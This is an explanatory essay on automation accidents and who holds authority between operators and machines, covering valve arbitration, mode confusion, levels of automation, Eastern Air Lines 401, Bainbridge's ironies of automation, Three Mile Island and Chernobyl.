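# Automation accidents and the question of who is in control: aviation, nuclear power and process plants

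## What authority means in an automated system

An automation accident is one in which equipment that runs by itself, or the way people worked with it, helped cause the harm. Such accidents happen in airliners, nuclear power stations, chemical plants, ships and cars. In many of them, a person and a machine could both command the same equipment, and someone was wrong about whose command would take effect. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically and that the reactor needed. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in 2018 and 2019, software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Neither always giving the human final authority nor always giving it to the machine would have saved both the reactor and the aircraft.

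Engineers usually draw the lesson that it should be decided in advance who may command what, that everyone should be shown the answer, and that each handover should be explicit. This lesson implies that unclear authority caused the accidents. Testing that claim requires a definition of being "in control", because the phrase covers several things, and a person or machine can have some of them without the others.

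### Authority and its neighbours

Authority is the right of a person or machine to command a piece of equipment and have that command prevail over others. Researchers who study how people and machines share a task usually distinguish authority from ability, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill, tools, information and time the task requires. Control means directing events by repeatedly perceiving, choosing and acting. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

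Ideally, people should have authority only over tasks they can do, and should answer only for outcomes they had the authority to change. Designers sometimes deliberately make exceptions. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving from around 2011, included an emergency function that took over when a collision was too close for a human to react. The driver still had the authority to override it, because the law at the time required that.

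Mistaken beliefs can also separate control from authority. If a driver thinks the automation is steering, but the automation is set to leave the steering to the driver, nobody steers and the car leaves the road. If the driver and the automation both steer, they pull against each other, which is unpleasant, but the driver can usually end it by taking over.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that only people answer for consequences and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. A machine can therefore hold authority, in the sense used here, but the blame still has to fall on somebody who operated, built, bought or approved it. All of these people therefore have a stake in how investigators describe an accident.

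Engineers also use "control authority" in a different sense, to mean a control's power, or how far and how fast a command can physically move the system. An operator may have the right to close a large valve but still need several minutes to do it with a handwheel.

### One valve, three commands

In a simple example, a tank fills through a single valve. An automatic controller reads the liquid level and adjusts the valve to keep the level steady. A trip, an automatic protective action that starts when a measurement crosses a limit, shuts the valve when a separate sensor shows the tank is nearly full. An operator can also set the valve from a console.

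The controller's gauge sticks at half full while the tank keeps filling. The controller commands the valve to 70% open, and the trip commands it closed. The operator asks for 30% to keep some flow going and avoid shutting down the unit upstream. The valve can take only one position, and the rule that picks among the commands is called arbitration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007) calls it "command prioritization", and some nuclear plants use dedicated priority modules for it. Here is what the valve does under three possible rules.

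| Priority rule | All three send commands | The operator sends none |
|---|---|---|
| Trip first, then operator, then controller | Closed | Closed |
| Operator first, then trip, then controller | 30% open | Closed |
| Latest command wins (the controller repeats its command every second, the others send theirs once) | 70% open | 70% open |

Under the latest-command rule, the device with the broken gauge ends up in control because it sends commands most often. Probably nobody would choose that outcome, but designers can easily create it by accident.

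The right-hand column matters because a trip-first plant and an operator-first plant behave identically as long as the operator leaves the valve alone. A crew could therefore work with this valve for years without discovering that they had the wrong rule in mind.

Whether an automatic trip or the operator should take priority depends on which is more likely to be right in the rare cases when they disagree, and that can differ from one hazard to the next. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives a reason to favour the trip. According to its *Control systems*, designers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best, after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But a trip relies on a sensor, which can also fail, and an operator may know something that the designer didn't foresee.

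Arbitration does not require software. Many control valves move by compressed air, and Instrumentation Tools' *SIS Final Control Elements* describes a common way to give the trip priority over the controller, which is to put a solenoid valve (a small electrically operated valve) in the air line. While current flows, the controller's air passes through to the actuator. When the trip cuts the current, the solenoid valve blocks that air and vents the air already in the actuator, and the main valve shuts. The controller may still be sending a signal for 70% open, but that signal no longer reaches the actuator.

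No priority rule would help if the tank's valve jammed open, because the trip would have full authority over the valve but be unable to close it. Coleman, an engineer at a valve manufacturer, warns in the article *Safety-Instrumented Systems* that a valve shared between controller and trip must never be able to cause the event it is there to stop. She also reports that the valve and its fittings can account for half or more of the failures of safety systems. The international standard for such systems, IEC 61511, advises keeping protection separate from ordinary control wherever possible.

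The example yields four questions to ask of any accident:

1. Whose command is in force? The position of the valve does not settle this. At 30% open it may be obeying the operator, or the controller may happen to be asking for the same thing.
2. Whose command prevails in a conflict? The table answers this. Ordinary operation does not.
3. How does authority change hands? The trip takes the valve from the controller when the level crosses the limit, and the awkward part is giving it back. If the trip resets itself as soon as the level drops, the controller with the stuck gauge starts filling the tank again. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer has adequately justified it.
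4. Who is told? HSE wants a protection system to indicate that a demand for action arose and also that the action took place. A lamp showing that the closing signal went out is no evidence that the valve moved.

These questions are a way to compare accidents from different industries. They don't come from a standard, and they will fit some accidents better than others.

### Modes

All four questions get harder when equipment has modes. A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to input, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television goes off because the remote was in TV mode. This is a mode error, an action that would have been right in the mode the person believed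 was active.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, describes mode errors as a joint breakdown. They require both a user who loses track of the setting and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different settings. According to Aviation Today, some people, including pilots, have gone back to using a separate remote for each device despite the clutter.

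If the remote switches back to TV mode by itself after a minute without use, an owner who set the mode correctly will be wrong about which mode it is in. This is an indirect mode change, which happens without an explicit instruction from the operator. It can also be a side effect of some other action.

*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, models an invented flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route, starting from a real aircraft's pilot guide. If the descending aircraft is still above its speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit begins to apply, the software replaces the pilot's target altitude with its own, levels the aircraft off, and resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears and later disappears,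 but the display of the active mode never changes, so the pilot has no direct way to know that the mode has changed. This could easily cause an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators did not expect. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding alerts for "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would make the indirect mode change visible without removing it.

They drew on an earlier list of six design features that make this kind of confusion more likely: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, poor feedback, unintended side effects and limits on the operator's authority. The last item shows that modes and authority are closely related, but they are different problems. Nobody else is commanding the television when a person uses the remote, so the mistake concerns only what a button will do. In the descent case, the software also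 substitutes its target for the pilot's, so the pilot can be wrong about whose command is in force. Investigators call both problems "mode confusion", but an accident of the remote-control kind is weak evidence for a lesson about authority.

Modes multiplied as operators' work shifted from controlling to supervising. In supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors automation that does the moment-to-moment controlling. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do. But supervisors have more to know. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that flexible automation requires the supervisor to choose among modes and then keep track of which one is active and what the automation is doing in it. Mode awareness means knowing this and what the automation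 will do next, and researchers have since measured it in experiments with airline pilots. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, expect mode confusion to grow as systems become more complex, and they adapted a hazard analysis method to look for it.

### Levels of automation

A common shortcut is to rate how automated a system is with a single number. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of giving the computer an instruction to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at 3 it also recommends one, and at 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer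 acts if the person approves, and at 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. At 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at 8 it does so only if asked, and at 9 only if its program determines that the person should know. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

The work hardly changes between levels 5 and 6, but a distracted operator who doesn't respond has in effect refused the action at level 5 and approved it at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in the conditions under which the system informs the operator of what it has done.

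Giving a whole vehicle or plant a single level of automation is misleading. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) found military planners doing this, and treating the levels as steps in a development plan. It objected that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and that each can have a different division between human and computer at a given time. In the tank example, the controller regulates the liquid level without anyone's approval, the trip acts and reports afterwards, and the operator alone decides how full the tank should be. An average of these would describe none of them, and an investigator could not use it to determine who or what controlled each function when the tank overflowed.

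Bradshaw and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels form a proper scale. A machine can be highly self-directed (free from outside control) but have little self-sufficiency (capacity to cope unaided). They call this combination over-trust, and it is unclear whether it belongs high or low on a single scale. Still, the Defense Science Board objected mainly to a misreading of the levels. The levels began as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a computer are doing at a given moment, and they remain useful for describing one function at one moment.

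### The limits of accident evidence

Accident reports are the richest source on how authority fails, but they are biased because investigators write them knowing how things ended. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats hindsight as a subject in its own right. It is a particular problem in studying authority, because so much depends on what somebody believed. Recorders capture switch positions and voices, but investigators have to infer beliefs, sometimes those of people who died. A warning that looks obvious in a report may have been one of dozens at the time.

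According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, stakeholders in aviation, industry, transport and medicine tend to blame failures on erratic individuals at the "sharp end", the people working directly with the equipment, and tend to stop looking for causes once they reach them. A report may end with the finding that an operator "failed to notice the mode", when it would be more useful to ask why the mode was so hard to notice.

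Accident reports leave out the cases that ended well. Suppose operators override a trip 100 times, are right 97 times and cause an accident three times. Investigators see only the three overrides that caused accidents, so overriding looks like a terrible idea. The reports also understate the value of trips, because a trip that prevents a disaster seldom gets its own report. Accidents alone can show that a given arrangement of authority can fail, but not how often it fails or whether the opposite arrangement would do better.

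Finally, causes act together. The tank overflows because a gauge stuck, the priority rule let another command override the trip's, the operator perhaps had the wrong rule in mind, and everything depended on one valve. A second valve that only the trip can command would probably prevent the overflow, even if the arbitration between commands remained as muddled as before. Simulator experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one factor at a time and counting successes as well as failures, though participants know that no lives are at risk.

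## Early autopilots and the human as backup, 1930s to 1983

The first automatic pilots did very little. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in New York in 1913, ten years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A gyroscope sensed how far the aircraft had tilted, and an electric motor pulled the control cables to level it. The device controlled two of the aircraft's three axes of rotation, and the pilot did the rest. Engineers improved autopilots through the 1920s and 1930s, and they became common in airliners after the Second World War.

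Journalists in the 1940s expected a lot from autopilots. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of who is held responsible for automated flight, quotes a Chicago reporter who wrote in 1946 that the pilot of a new automatic aircraft had only to monitor the equipment from take-off until the aircraft stopped on the landing strip. The next year, a US military transport flew itself from Newfoundland to England on instructions from punched cards. According to *Time* magazine, most of the crew had little to do, so they played cards and read books.

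The crew were on board in case something went wrong. The usual view was that the pilot remained answerable for the flight because the autopilot assisted and the pilot could always take over. Holding the pilot answerable is fair only if the pilot really can take over, which requires knowing when to do so.

### How the law kept the pilot responsible

American regulators wrote this view into the rules. One certification rule for small aircraft requires either that pilots can disengage the autopilot quickly or that one pilot can overpower it by force on the controls. Another rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" over it. Together, the rules give the pilot priority over the autopilot and the means to override it.

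Under 2011 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an aircraft must remain safe after an autopilot malfunction if the pilot starts correcting three seconds after recognising the problem, or one second after recognising it during manoeuvres and approaches. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support either figure. Because both periods start at recognition, they cover slow reactions but not a failure to notice the problem.

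Courts mostly followed the rules. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), as Elish and Hwang describe it, a small aircraft crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a large jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for giving the pilot improper instructions. But the court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and blamed the pilot for leaving it off and misusing other instruments. A pilot could therefore be at fault for not using automation, as well as for using it badly.

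*Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) concerned an airliner that had flown into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The court sided with the manufacturer, Bendix, partly because its manual warned that someone might operate the switch by accident. The ruling left the crew to guard against a known design weakness.

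Courts did not always blame the pilot. One appeals court put the burden on American Airlines to show that it could not have prevented an autopilot malfunction that injured a passenger. Another upheld a verdict against the manufacturer Piper after evidence showed that an autopilot had malfunctioned while disengaging. Still, Elish and Hwang conclude that the operator became a "liability sponge", taking the blame for actions spread across a whole system, an idea Elish later developed as the "moral crumple zone". Their cases are few, and settlements leave no ruling to study. They also note that crashes tend to destroy the evidence, and that plaintiffs who do have physical evidence against a manufacturer usually win. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect what plaintiffs could prove rather than what judges thought about pilots.

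### Eastern Air Lines 401

Ten years after *Goldsmith*, a crew did lose an autopilot function without knowing it. On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 from New York was approaching Miami with 163 passengers and 13 crew. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, had entered service four months earlier. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the unlit Everglades. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying by hand, to engage the autopilot.

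The nose gear was in fact down and locked, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the first officer removed the light assembly and jammed it while putting it back. Both pilots became absorbed in freeing it. The second officer climbed down into a bay under the cockpit to check the gear through an optical sight, but could see nothing in the dark.

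The L-1011's autopilot had two main modes. In command mode, it followed a heading, pitch setting or route that the crew had selected. In control-wheel steering, its basic mode, it held the aircraft's attitude (the angle of its nose and wings) until a pilot changed it by pressing lightly on the control wheel. The crew could add altitude hold to either mode to keep the aircraft at its current height.

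A pilot could release altitude hold by pushing or pulling on the wheel with a force of 15 pounds when using one of this aircraft's two autopilot computers, or 20 pounds when using the other. The autopilot then stayed on but kept only the attitude steady. The lever that engaged the autopilot didn't move, and no disconnection warning appeared. Normally, a light above the instrument panel went out and the letters "ALT" vanished from both pilots' displays.

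At 23:37:24 the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt, and the aircraft began to sink at 200 feet per minute. The NTSB reasoned that a pilot could have caused such a jolt only by releasing altitude hold, deliberately or accidentally. It suggested that the captain might have leaned on the wheel while turning to send the second officer below. That is plausible but unproven, and the report's timeline puts the captain's order 16 seconds before the jolt. Later summaries have omitted this uncertainty. A table in Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, states as fact that a light force on the wheel released altitude hold.

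The aircraft lost 100 feet before a small nose-up movement stopped the descent. Whoever made that correction probably still thought altitude hold was on. About 160 seconds before impact, engine power began to fall in steps. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had deliberately eased back the throttles because the aircraft was flying too fast, and had looked only at the airspeed. Altitude hold would have raised the nose to compensate, but the autopilot was in control-wheel steering and did not. The loss of power, along with slight nose-down movements of the controls, started a descent that nobody noticed.

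A chime sounded for half a second when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. An amber light should also have flashed, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. A Miami controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display, where brief false readings were common, and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew asked to turn back. Twenty-one seconds later, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the swamp seven seconds after that. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

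### Who was flying?

The first of the four questions, whose command was in force, has different answers for heading, engine power and altitude. The autopilot was steering the heading the crew had selected, and the pilots were setting the engine power. Nobody was commanding the altitude. The 2,000 feet still showing in the selection window no longer controlled the aircraft's height, though both pilots evidently thought the autopilot was holding that altitude.

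The pilot's input overrode altitude hold when the two conflicted, as the designers intended. If the NTSB's suggestion is right, an accidental nudge had the same effect as a deliberate command. Requiring more force would have made such accidents rarer, but it would also have made it harder for a pilot to take over intentionally.

Authority over altitude therefore shifted without anyone having to intend it, which made this an indirect mode change. The pilots also never properly handed over control among themselves. Good practice and Eastern's training called for one pilot to watch the flight's progress at all times, but the captain didn't make sure that anyone did. The NTSB noted the lack of a "positive delegation of aircraft control".

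The system indicated the change by turning off a light and the letters "ALT", which was easy to miss for anyone looking elsewhere. The NTSB also raised the possibility that a push of 15 to 20 pounds had released altitude hold on one computer while "ALT" stayed lit on the first officer's side. It discounted this because it believed the crew were using the other computer, although it couldn't establish which one was engaged.

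Eastern had banned its pilots from flying in control-wheel steering, but the aircraft could still enter that mode, and the ban left pilots with little experience of it. The NTSB found that the crew did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude, and that other pilots did not know this either.

Even so, the NTSB named the crew's failure to monitor their instruments as the probable cause. It recommended making the altitude light also flash below 2,500 feet, making the nose gear easier to inspect, and considering procedures for controllers to help crews who strayed from their altitude. None of its recommendations would have changed how altitude hold released or how the cockpit displayed the release. According to the FAA's later review, *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the crash helped lead airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains crews to divide tasks and speak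 up.

The emphasis on monitoring has some merit. The altimeters were working, and a pilot assigned to watch them would probably have saved the aircraft, however unclear the autopilot's display was. Flight 401 supports making handovers explicit, both between colleagues and between people and machines. It is little help in deciding who should prevail in a conflict between crew and autopilot, because nobody in the cockpit knew there was anything to dispute.

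### Wiener and Curry's doubts

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, used Flight 401 as an example when they questioned the push for more cockpit automation. The NTSB had found that the plane's autopilot was still on in its basic mode, but in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) they wrote that it had "disengaged", and the FAA's review also describes a disconnection. The difference matters because a crew who check only whether the autopilot is on would find nothing wrong.

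Their main argument was that engineers could now automate almost any cockpit function and should ask whether they ought to automate each one. They took the benefits seriously, citing one airline's figures that a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. They also credited the ground proximity warning system, an automatic alarm, with a sharp fall in crashes into terrain after Congress required it in 1974.

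Automation could also produce the errors it was meant to prevent. Some propeller aircraft have a device that detects when an engine has lost power during take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. It is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. In March 1979 a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine of a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles. The crew then shut down the other engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and came down in the Pacific.

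Wiener and Curry also worried about autopilots that fail "gracefully", so gently that the crew do not notice. A Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged this way. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous kind, because it works well enough for crews to trust it but fails often enough to surprise them, while very unreliable equipment at least keeps its operators in practice.

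The evidence on fading skills was thinner. One training manager reported that good first officers became passive after eight or nine months on the L-1011, and that the airline had doubled their route training before they became captains on the older 707. Wiener and Curry acknowledged that no accident investigation had yet cited a loss of flying skill as a contributing factor. In their guidelines, they recommended systems whose workings an operator could easily interpret, and crews trained and motivated to monitor them, rather than a halt to automation.

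### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the backup role might be flawed in itself. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect.

Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and these create new problems for the operators. The designer also can't automate everything, so the operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support. The two main tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

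Operators need skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

It also requires two kinds of knowledge. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute. They also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to a sudden failure has to act before forming that picture. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former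 manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster and more accurate than a person, that person can't check every decision as it happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

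Bainbridge's argument, which combines laboratory findings with reasoning about jobs, shows that automation can erode a pilot's ability to take over, even when the pilot has the legal right and the mechanical means to do so. It doesn't show that automation makes plants or aircraft less safe overall. Bainbridge herself cited an experiment in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

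Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. She also recommended teaching them general strategies, since they cannot rehearse an unforeseen fault. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to the field of human factors, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also make a problem worse.

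Drawing on experiments in which a computer took over some of a person's tasks, Bainbridge wrote that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same trouble as a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. She thought a person should be the backup only in some cases. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically, and if a fault leaves several minutes to think, an operator can do it. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor like those at Three Mile Island, she called for a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

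## Operators against automatic protection: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 1979 to 1986

Three Mile Island had the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for pressurised water reactors, and on 28 March 1979 it started when it should have. The operators cut it back because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through an open valve. Seven years later, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, operators ran a reactor with some of its protections switched off, but the reactor's emergency shutdown system was itself dangerous.

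### How the reactor stays cool

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core, where the nuclear fuel heats it. High pressure keeps this water from boiling. It then flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% as much as before, so cooling has to continue.

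A tank called the pressuriser connects to the reactor's cooling system and holds water with steam above it. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. That works as long as the only steam is at the top of the pressuriser. If the pressure drops far enough, water starts to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushes water out into the pressuriser. The level then rises even though the system is running short of water.

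A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opens automatically when the pressure gets too high and should close again when the pressure falls. If it sticks open, operators can close a second valve on the same line, the block valve. If the pressure drops sharply, high-pressure injection pumps automatically force extra water into the system.

Instructors had taught the operators never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill with water until no steam cushion remains. Pressure in a solid system is hard to control, and equipment can break.

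### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The plant's second reactor was running at 97% power when its feedwater pumps began to stop, 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Water had probably leaked into the air system that operated some nearby valves, as it had at least twice before. The plant responded normally. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

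At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the power that had opened it, but the valve stayed open. A light on the control panel showed that the power was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a valve was closed on each of their two lines. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed, one of which was under a yellow maintenance tag. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. The crew found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it gave the crew another problem to solve.

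Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started high-pressure injection, and two large pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level in the pressuriser kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he had thought the injection was excessive and the system would soon be solid, or completely full of water. About a minute after he cut the flow, the water in the reactor reached boiling point. Steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser, which seemed to confirm that the system held too much water, and the crew began draining some.

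More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," operator Craig Faust said later. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

There were signs of a leak. The pipe that drained the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew were used to readings near 200°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled temperatures of about 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm indicated a high water level in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, but the crew did not connect the alarm with the relief valve.

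Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training and switched off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to prevent damage to the pumps and pipes. This ended the forced flow of water through the core, and the top of the core was soon uncovered.

The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, ending a leak that had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. The crew did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour, and then kept the flow high for only 18 minutes.

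By then the core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health.

### Did the operators cause it?

The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. Other investigations had concluded from this, with good reason, that operator error was the fundamental cause. The crew should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature after injection began that the reactor was losing coolant. They also had two hours to notice other signs, and they overrode a protective system that was working correctly.

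The commission accepted that the operators could have prevented the damage, but wanted to know why trained people had done the opposite. It found that their training covered normal running much better than serious accidents. Their procedures were confusing, and an operator could read them as calling for the actions the crew took. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

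The best evidence for the commission's view came from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the injection, apparently because of the rising level. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9% power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. Since crews at two plants misread the same pattern in the same way, it is unlikely that the Three Mile Island crew were unusually careless.

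Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the warnings on to the plants.

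The commission traced this neglect partly to regulators' focus on the rupture of a huge pipe, which only automatic equipment could handle in time. Smaller leaks develop slowly, and controlling them may depend on operators. A major government study had shown in 1974 that smaller leaks were much more likely than large ruptures and could have the same consequences, but the NRC had made little systematic use of the study.

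Roger Mattson, an NRC director, testified that people had assumed "the operator was a force for good" and that leaving operators out of a safety analysis therefore made it more cautious. Such an analysis would miss any accident in which the operators throttle the emergency pumps.

The commission has the better explanation, because blaming the crew does not account for Davis-Besse. But its explanation has little to do with unclear authority. The Three Mile Island operators knew they had the authority to reduce the injection, and the pumps responded to their controls. They misjudged how much water the reactor held, and they lacked a clear rule about when to use their authority.

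### Showing the command or the state

The relief valve's light showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. A sensor on the valve could have shown that it was open. The two indications differ only when a valve sticks, which is when operators most need to know its position. A misleading valve display also contributed to an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994.

Engineers commonly draw the lesson that a panel should show the state of equipment and not just the command sent to it. Showing both is better, because a mismatch reveals the fault. If one light had read "commanded closed" and another "open", the crew at Three Mile Island would probably have closed the block valve within minutes. The crew at Davis-Besse took about 20 minutes to close theirs.

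However, the pressuriser gauge correctly showed a high water level, yet it misled the crew more seriously than the light did. The crew wrongly inferred from it that the reactor was full. The hot drain pipe was also a true sign of the valve's state, but they had learned to discount it because of an old leak. Accurate readings therefore aren't enough if operators need to know something else. The President's Commission noted that the control room showed both the pressure and the temperature of the cooling water, but had no direct indication that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators had to work that out for themselves while the alarms were sounding.

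### Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which cooling water boils inside the core. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and steam absorbs far fewer. Extra boiling could therefore speed up the reaction, which caused more boiling. The strength of this effect depended partly on the fuel and on how many control rods were in the core.

The control rods also had a design flaw. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. If many rods were fully withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power before reducing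 it, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could supply electricity if the plant lost outside power. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28 the power fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons investigators never established, and the operators could raise it only to about 200. By then almost all the control rods were outside the core. The staff changed the plan on the spot and went ahead. Soon after the test began at 01:23, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, though nobody knows for certain why. As the rods started to move in, a power surge destroyed the reactor.

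That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an improbable series of violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers gave that account great weight in their *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), but revised their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. In 1986 they had believed that the staff disabled three protections, and INSAG-7 reassessed each one.

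| Protection | What the staff did | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it for about 11 hours | Yes, with the Chief Engineer's approval, which they had | None |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Disabled it about 40 minutes before the test | Yes, and procedures required it at low power | Leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
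| Automatic shutdown if water runs low in the steam drums, which separate steam from water | Left it at a lower trip level than the rules required | No, but the protection still worked at the lower level | None |

Staff could easily disable a protection by connecting a jumper wire across accessible terminals, and written procedures permitted this in some circumstances. The procedures sometimes conflicted. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted with INSAG-7, found that one document let the Chief Engineer switch off the automatic start of emergency cooling, while another required the cooling system to be ready. The commission counted the disconnection as a violation, but INSAG-7 did not. The night shift had little chance of being sure what the rules allowed, since investigators with years to read them disagreed.

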